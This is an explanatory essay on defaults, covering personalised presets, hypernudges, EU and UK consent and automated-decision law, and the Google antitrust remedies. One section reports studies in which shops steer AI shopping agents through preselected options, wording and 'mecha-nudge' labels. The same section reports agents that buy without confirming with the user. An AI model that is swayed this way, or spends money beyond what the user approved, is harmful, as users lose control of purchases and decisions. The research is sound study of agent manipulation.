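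Even a default that is the same for every customer can bring in a lot of money. Goldstein and colleagues describe a European railway that began adding seat reservations to online tickets unless the customer unticked a box, which raised the share of tickets with a reservation from 9% to 47%. Each reservation cost only one or two euros, but the change earned the railway an extra $40 million a year. With a prediction for each passenger, the railway could have added reservations only for people who were unlikely to notice.

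Suppose a software company earns $2 a month from its Basic plan and $10 from Premium. Two customers are each 80% likely to prefer Basic, but one notices 90% of presets and the other only 40%. Customers who notice the preset pick the plan they prefer, but an unwanted Premium preset annoys them and costs the company an average of $3 in lost business.

| Customer | Preset that fits best | Change in expected profit if Premium is preset instead of Basic | Preset that earns most |
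|---|---|---|---|
| Notices 90% of presets | Basic | −$1.36 | Basic |
| Notices 40% of presets | Basic | +$3.84 | Premium |

The second customer has a 60% chance of overlooking the preset, which earns the company an extra $8, or $4.80 on average. There is a 32% chance that they notice it and object, which costs the company $0.96 on average, leaving an average net gain of $3.84.

Both customers want the same thing, but only the less attentive one gets the expensive preset. Attentive customers, who are the most likely to complain, see nothing wrong. The keep rate would also look respectable, because 68% of the less attentive customers would stay on Premium, although only 20% want it. An auditor could look for this problem by comparing the presets given to customers who have similar tastes but differ in how often they check their settings.

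Higher revenue doesn't always come at the customer's expense. When Goldstein and colleagues had a European carmaker preset well-equipped cars instead of basic ones, the average price rose by more than $1,500 and customers were no less satisfied. But a company that optimises only for revenue cannot tell this case from the Premium one.

### Defaults based on who someone is

Porat and Strahilevitz suggest that the law could use different inheritance defaults for men and women who die without a will. They cite research that found that 55% of married fathers left everything to their spouse, compared with 34% of married mothers. In a more ambitious version, courts would predict a person's wishes from what they bought during their lifetime.

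The simple version would improve little on a single rule. If men and women without wills are equal in number and want the same things as those who make wills, the best single rule would leave the spouse less than everything and be wrong for 44.5% of people. A rule that left everything to men's spouses and less than everything to women's would be wrong for 39.5%. Both figures are too low, because "less than everything" covers many ways of dividing an estate.

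To get that 5-point improvement, the state would have to treat people differently because of their sex. Porat and Strahilevitz acknowledge that such crude rules can be morally problematic, and expect predictions based on many facts to work better. But such predictions need more personal data, and people who know how the system works may change their behaviour to get a better default. People's values also change. Someone who has quit smoking is only slightly inconvenienced if a hotel keeps giving them a smoking room, but nobody can correct an out-of-date prediction about a dead person's estate.

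Privacy settings seem a natural use for personalised defaults because consumers differ in how they want technology companies to use their data, as a US survey by Strahilevitz and Luguri (2019) found. But a company has to analyse someone's data to predict whether they would object to the analysis. In *Personalized Privacy* (2020), a reply to Porat and Strahilevitz, Birnhack emphasises people's right to decide for themselves what happens to data about them, which implies that correctly predicting someone's choice doesn't amount to getting their consent.

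Sunstein, by contrast, sees personalised defaults as a way to delegate more decisions and save time. In *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's book, Doerfler imagines Amazon picking people's toilet paper and a dating site picking their dates unless they object. Many people would be relieved not to have to choose toilet paper, but many would want to choose their own dates even if the site's predictions were excellent.

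### Hypernudges and visible predictions

In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" for influence of this kind. A printed form gives everyone the same default, but software can adjust a default for each user and keep adjusting it as they respond. Yeung worries that people can't easily notice or resist such influence, so a formal right to refuse gives them little protection.

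There is some evidence that personalising nudges makes them more powerful. In 2020, Eyal Peer and colleagues reported that password nudges matched to people's decision-making styles worked better than the same nudge for everyone. These nudges prompted people to choose a stronger password and did not set a default. Most users would share that goal, but a company could use the same technique for a goal they don't share.

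One reply to Yeung is that giving everyone the same default also influences them, and leaves more of them with something they don't want. In the summaries example, personalising reduced the number of people stuck with an unwanted default from 13 to 7. This reply is good if the system tries to choose what each user wants, but not if it presets Premium for users who won't notice.

Porat and Strahilevitz also reply by proposing to personalise the information people get as well as their defaults. Pregnant women, for example, would see the warnings most relevant to them. This could help people notice a default that matters, but a company that chooses the default shouldn't also be the only one choosing what to disclose.

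Neither reply deals with the difficulty of organising a complaint. Australian customers could compare notes about Microsoft's cheaper plan because they had all received much the same emails. If every customer saw a different preset, they would find it harder to tell that anything was wrong.

Companies could also show users what they have predicted. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) tested how people react to this in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* Participants could give any share of a sum of money to someone else. An AI system trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used basic facts about each participant to predict whether they would give 0–25%, 25–50% or 50–100%. One group saw the prediction before deciding and another didn't. In a third group, whether participants saw it depended on an earlier participant acting as a human overseer.

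Seeing a prediction didn't significantly affect whether people gave an amount outside the predicted range, but they tended to give less. The exception was those most prone to resist pressure, who did give less than the predicted range. Giving fell most when the overseer had withheld the prediction. These participants can't have been reacting to its content, so they may have resented being predicted at all or having someone else decide what they could see. The predictions covered wide ranges and no amount was preset, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a visible personalised default, but it suggests that human oversight won't necessarily make them more comfortable with one.

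### When an AI agent meets a default

An AI agent can go further than a personalised default by making the choice and acting on it. Owens and Law (2026) report in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that in May 2026 Google unveiled Universal Cart, a shopping hub for agents, and promoted updates to a protocol that lets agents complete purchases on their own.

The websites where agents shop for users have their own defaults. Many agents accept defaults more readily than people do, even though agents don't get bored or run out of time to question them.

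Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, tested 14 models on a game that other researchers had designed for people. Players choose one of several baskets of prizes and can pay to see part of what each contains. In some rounds, the game offers one basket as the default, which players can accept or decline. People chose that basket 51% of the time when it wasn't the default and 88% of the time when it was. Four models, including GPT-4o, took the default every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 34% to 99%. Five stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people.

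Accepting the default usually helped, because the researchers had picked the basket with the most prizes. The default raised people's average score from 161 points to 175, and nearly all the models scored 175–179. A company that tested its agent only on results would therefore miss the problem until the agent encountered a bad default. People weren't very discerning either. They accepted the default about as often when it wasn't the best basket as when it was, according to an earlier version of the research, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025).

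Extra reasoning made the models more resistant to defaults, but it was expensive. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time. At a medium level, it took the default less often than people did but cost more than 100 times as much to run. Even a low level cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimum.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, September 2026) used newer models and a more realistic task. In the study, 3,600 agents running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic bought groceries in a simulated online shop, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. When the shop preselected a product, agents without reasoning bought it 92% of the time and agents with high reasoning 86%. With no preselection, the figure was 50%.

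The default effect is larger than it might appear from these figures. The researchers preselected one set of products for half of the agents and the rival set for the other half, so on average, agents without reasoning bought a product 92% of the time when it was preselected and 8% of the time when its rival was. That is a default effect of 84 percentage points, compared with 72 points for agents with high reasoning and an average of 27 points for yes-or-no choices in Jachimowicz and colleagues' review of human studies.

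Reasoning helped some models much more than others. It reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of preselected products from 84% to 48%, which is no higher than chance and so shows no default effect. But it slightly increased the rate at which agents bought a product that the shop described as having the highest customer satisfaction, from 96% to 98%. A shop could therefore use such descriptions if its defaults stopped working.

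The agents' instructions were only to pick the products they preferred for a meal with friends. The agents had no information about the user's tastes, so accepting the preselected milk may not have harmed the user. A harder test would give the agent a preference that the preset contradicts.

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (October 2026) showed in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* how much the wording of a default can matter. In one of their two games, seven models decided how many tokens (0 to 30) to take from a resource shared by four players. The researchers added a pre-filled number and measured how much more likely each model became to choose it. In the other game, players contributed tokens towards a shared target.

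| Wording of the default | Average increase when taking tokens | Average increase when contributing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, and the player can change it | 53 points | 41 points |
| Pre-filled, and the player may keep it or choose another | 70 points | 43 points |
| Shown by default, and the player should select whatever they prefer | 42 points | 15 points |
| Suggested by the system | 70 points | 32 points |

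The first two wordings mean almost the same thing. Yet when the pre-filled number was 26, which no sensible strategy recommends, GPT-5.4 had a 27% chance of choosing it under the first wording and an 88% chance under the second. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the choice of model. That seems too strong for the contribution game, where the default had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 and one other model, however the researchers phrased it. But a developer can't assume that an agent unaffected by a default in one test will be unaffected everywhere.

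### Whose default prevails

If a user gives an agent no instructions, the agent usually keeps the shop's default, so the shop in effect makes the choice. Suppose the 100 email users had sent agents to set up their accounts without saying which summaries they wanted. If these agents followed presets as often as agents without reasoning did in the grocery shop, about 34 of the 40 users who wanted long summaries would have got short ones because of the preset, compared with about 13 if they had set up the accounts themselves.

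Agents also have their own tendencies. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), agents with no instructions about the user's values favoured cheaper products, and all the milk and headphones they chose were among the cheapest 40% of the options. Someone who cared more about sound quality than price would have had to say so. Even that might not have been enough, because agents told about a user's values discussed them at length but then tended to choose whatever was easiest to justify.

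*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested how a model chooses between sellers of the same product on Amazon, where an algorithm called Buy Box normally picks the default seller. Specific instructions brought the model's choices closer to what the user needed. An agent could therefore help its user avoid relying on Amazon's default, provided that the user knows what to ask for.

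Sellers can adapt to agents as well. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 shopping trials with 17 models, varying prices, ratings, product order and labels such as "best seller". Each of these changed people's choices by about 4 to 10 percentage points, but some agents' choices by more than 90.

In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh use the term "mecha-nudge" for a change that steers AI agents without making a page materially worse for people. They have developed a way to measure such changes across millions of Etsy product listings. A customer checking on the agent might see nothing unusual on the page. Cherep told Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, that developers may be able to detect and remove malicious attacks, but agents have to learn to handle nudges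 because they will always exist.

The agent's developer also decides how readily it spends money. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) is about personalising the point at which an agent may buy something without asking. The paper's test agent is told that the user wants a purchase, not a suggestion, and that stopping at a recommendation leaves the task unfinished. Buying is therefore the default, and the user may not see the product until after the agent has paid. Even an accurate prediction that someone would like a product doesn't show that they have agreed to buy it.

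Halimeh and colleagues suggest that shops label preselected options in a form that agents can read, so that the agents can give those options less weight. Shops that profit from their defaults have little reason to do this. The researchers also suggest that agents check important actions against the user's criteria before taking them. The agent's developer could add this check without the shop's help, but would have to pay for the extra computing or charge the user for it.

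## When the law treats an accepted default as the user's decision

A court would have to rule on whether the 650 followers in the automatic replies example decided anything. If a company needs its users' consent, a judge has to say whether leaving a setting alone counts. If a bank refuses a loan because of a computer-generated score, a judge may have to say whether the bank or the software made the decision. EU and UK law have detailed rules on both questions, but they don't all fit the same view of defaults.

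### Pre-ticked boxes

In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on whether silence counts as consent. The online gaming company Planet49 ran a prize draw in September 2013, with two boxes under the address form. The first, which entrants had to tick to take part, allowed sponsors to send them offers. The second was already ticked and allowed Planet49 to store cookies, small files that recorded what entrants did on advertisers' websites. Entrants could untick this box and still take part.

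A German federation of consumer organisations sued. An appeals court in Frankfurt accepted the second box, partly because users would realise that they could untick it. The CJEU rejected this view that users keep the decision because they can change the setting. The judges held that consent requires active behaviour, and that a pre-ticked box doesn't show whether the user agreed, because some users may not have read the text or even noticed the box. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, now expressly rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent.

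Keep rates have the same problem, because they can't show whether users agreed or weren't paying attention. The judges didn't have to find that most entrants had overlooked the box, or that Planet49 had decided for them, so they rejected the second view without adopting the first.

It also leaves much of Planet49's design alone. Entrants ticked the first box themselves, but they couldn't enter the draw without doing so. The German court hadn't asked whether such consent was freely given, so the CJEU didn't rule on that. A link beside the box opened a list of 57 companies, each with its own "Unsubscribe" link. Here entrants met a second default. If they didn't remove enough companies, Planet49 chose up to 30 that could contact them. To make the selection themselves, entrants would apparently have had to click at least 27 links.

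Article 22 of the EU's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive separately requires traders to get a customer's express consent before charging for anything on top of the main product. If a trader instead uses a default option that the customer has to reject to avoid the charge, the customer can claim the money back. The railway that pre-ticked seat reservations would now owe a refund to any passenger who asked, including those who would have reserved a seat anyway. The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to work out what each passenger wanted.

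The rule covers only payments added to the main price, so it doesn't apply to AI features that cost nothing extra. It also may not help subscribers whose whole plan becomes more expensive because AI was added, as happened to Microsoft's Australian customers.

### Where opt-out remains lawful

Consent is only one of the legal grounds for using personal data. A company can also rely on "legitimate interests" if it needs the data for a legitimate purpose and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh that purpose. It doesn't have to ask them first, but they can object. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), AI companies already often train models on this basis, although its legality is disputed.

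The EU may soon settle the dispute in the companies' favour. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this ground for AI into the GDPR, along with an "unconditional right to object", as Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) explains. Member states opposed the change in an April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but included a version of it in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations after that will determine the final text.

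The two versions differ in how hard it would be to leave the default. The member states' version relies on the GDPR's existing right to object. For most uses of data, a person who objects must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. Under the Commission's version, a person could object without giving reasons, and the company would have to comply.

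The privacy group noyb strongly opposes the member states' text, arguing in *AI* (2026) that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. Cornelißen reads the text more narrowly, because legitimate interests would still involve weighing the company's interests against those of the people affected. This reading seems closer to the wording. But noyb points out that the rule would apply to people who have never been an AI company's customers, and to things they posted decades ago. These people have no account settings to check and may never learn that there is anything to object to. Objecting late may also achieve little. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" once a model has learned from the data.

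The GDPR's legitimate interests basis comes closest to the delegation view, because it lets a company decide for people only if the result is reasonable on balance and they can object. Unlike real delegation, though, it doesn't require people to know that they have handed over a decision. Companies must inform them, but they may not read the notice.

The member states' position would also change cookie banners. Websites would have to let visitors refuse with one click, then wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose, rather than the six months the Commission had proposed. Someone who always refuses could therefore get three requests a year from each site instead of two. The member states also dropped a plan to let people refuse once in their browser and oblige websites to respect that choice. People would have to keep refusing, like the advertisers who found Meta's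 AI features switched on again.

### When producing a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company can make them only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. A company could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

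The CJEU dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. But according to Verfassungsblog (2023), the German court handling the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

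The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, neither company might have had to answer for the decision, because the agency could have said it hadn't decided anything and the lender might not have known how the agency calculated the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the judges also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it protects people who never invoke it.

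Of these rules, this one comes closest to the view that whoever sets the default makes the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender keeps formal authority, but the ruling recognises that the agency may have real authority. However, a lender that chooses its own cut-off score also makes a policy decision, as Kentucky's legislature did when it chose which defendants would be recommended for release.

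The evidence that low scores nearly always led to refusal has the same weakness as a low override rate, because lenders might have refused many of those applicants anyway. A court could get better evidence by comparing similar applicants just above and below the cut-off, as Albright did with bail decisions.

The ruling probably doesn't cover weaker influence. Kentucky's judges overruled most of the recommendations, so it would be hard to say they drew strongly on them, even though the recommendations changed some of their decisions.

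### A duty to guard against automation bias

The EU's AI Act (2024) tries to improve human review. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Companies must also enable reviewers to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

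Article 14 therefore reflects an important part of the first view, that someone with the right to overrule software may not really control the outcome. Its remedy is less convincing, because the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on AI and wrong recommendations still made their diagnoses less accurate. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A regulator could measure the share they catch by planting mistakes, as researchers have done.

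The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This is a protective default, since a match that the reviewers ignore leads to no action.

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports. Even then, it won't cover most of the AI features that companies switch on by default, such as email summaries and advertising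 tools, because they aren't classed as high-risk.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The new test has applied in full since 5 February 2026. Anyone assessing a decision must consider how far it relied on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify, with Parliament's approval, what does or doesn't count as meaningful. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, interprets meaningful involvement as more than a token gesture.

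The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. A UK process like Cigna's, in which doctors signed rejections in batches, would probably fail the general test because the doctors' involvement was hardly meaningful. It would pass the intelligence services' test because the doctors had the opportunity to disagree. Under that test, unlike the general one, a decision remains a person's as long as they can change it.

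Failing the general test has milder consequences in the UK than under the EU's rule. Most solely automated decisions are now lawful in the UK unless they use sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get human intervention.

An automated decision has thus become a default for the person it affects, because it stands unless they challenge it. If people in the UK contested automated decisions as rarely as UnitedHealth's patients allegedly appealed, only about two in 1,000 would use this safeguard. The EU's prohibition doesn't depend on people complaining, although its exceptions allow many automated decisions.

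### The power to buy a default

In a monopoly case, a judge considers whether rivals had a fair chance to compete, which is a different question from whether users made a decision. After Google lost United States v. Google, the case over its search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in September 2025 that it can't make exclusive distribution deals for its search engine, its Chrome browser, or its AI products, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google also can't require phone makers to preinstall Gemini in exchange for access to the Play Store, or stop them from offering a rival's AI assistant. But it can still pay them to preinstall Gemini and to make its search engine the default, and Mehta declined to require choice screens.

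The ruling that Google broke the law fits the first view, since it rested partly on the power of defaults. The remedies mainly protect device makers' freedom to choose. Limiting default deals to one year lets Apple reconsider its choice regularly, but an iPhone owner still starts with whatever Apple picked.

Both sides have appealed. US antitrust enforcers want the appeals court to reverse the part of the ruling that lets Google keep sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states among them want a ban on payments for default status on phones. They argue that without one, Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to overturn the whole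 verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for their search appeal to be heard as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so the remedies could still change. The two sides also disagree about what the existing order requires. Google has told the trial court that some of the enforcers' proposed measures go further than the judge intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

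Even a complete ban on payments would leave many AI defaults in place. The order applies only to Google, and a company that makes both the software and the assistant doesn't need to buy a default position. Microsoft can preset Copilot in Windows, and Google can preset Gemini on its own Pixel phones.
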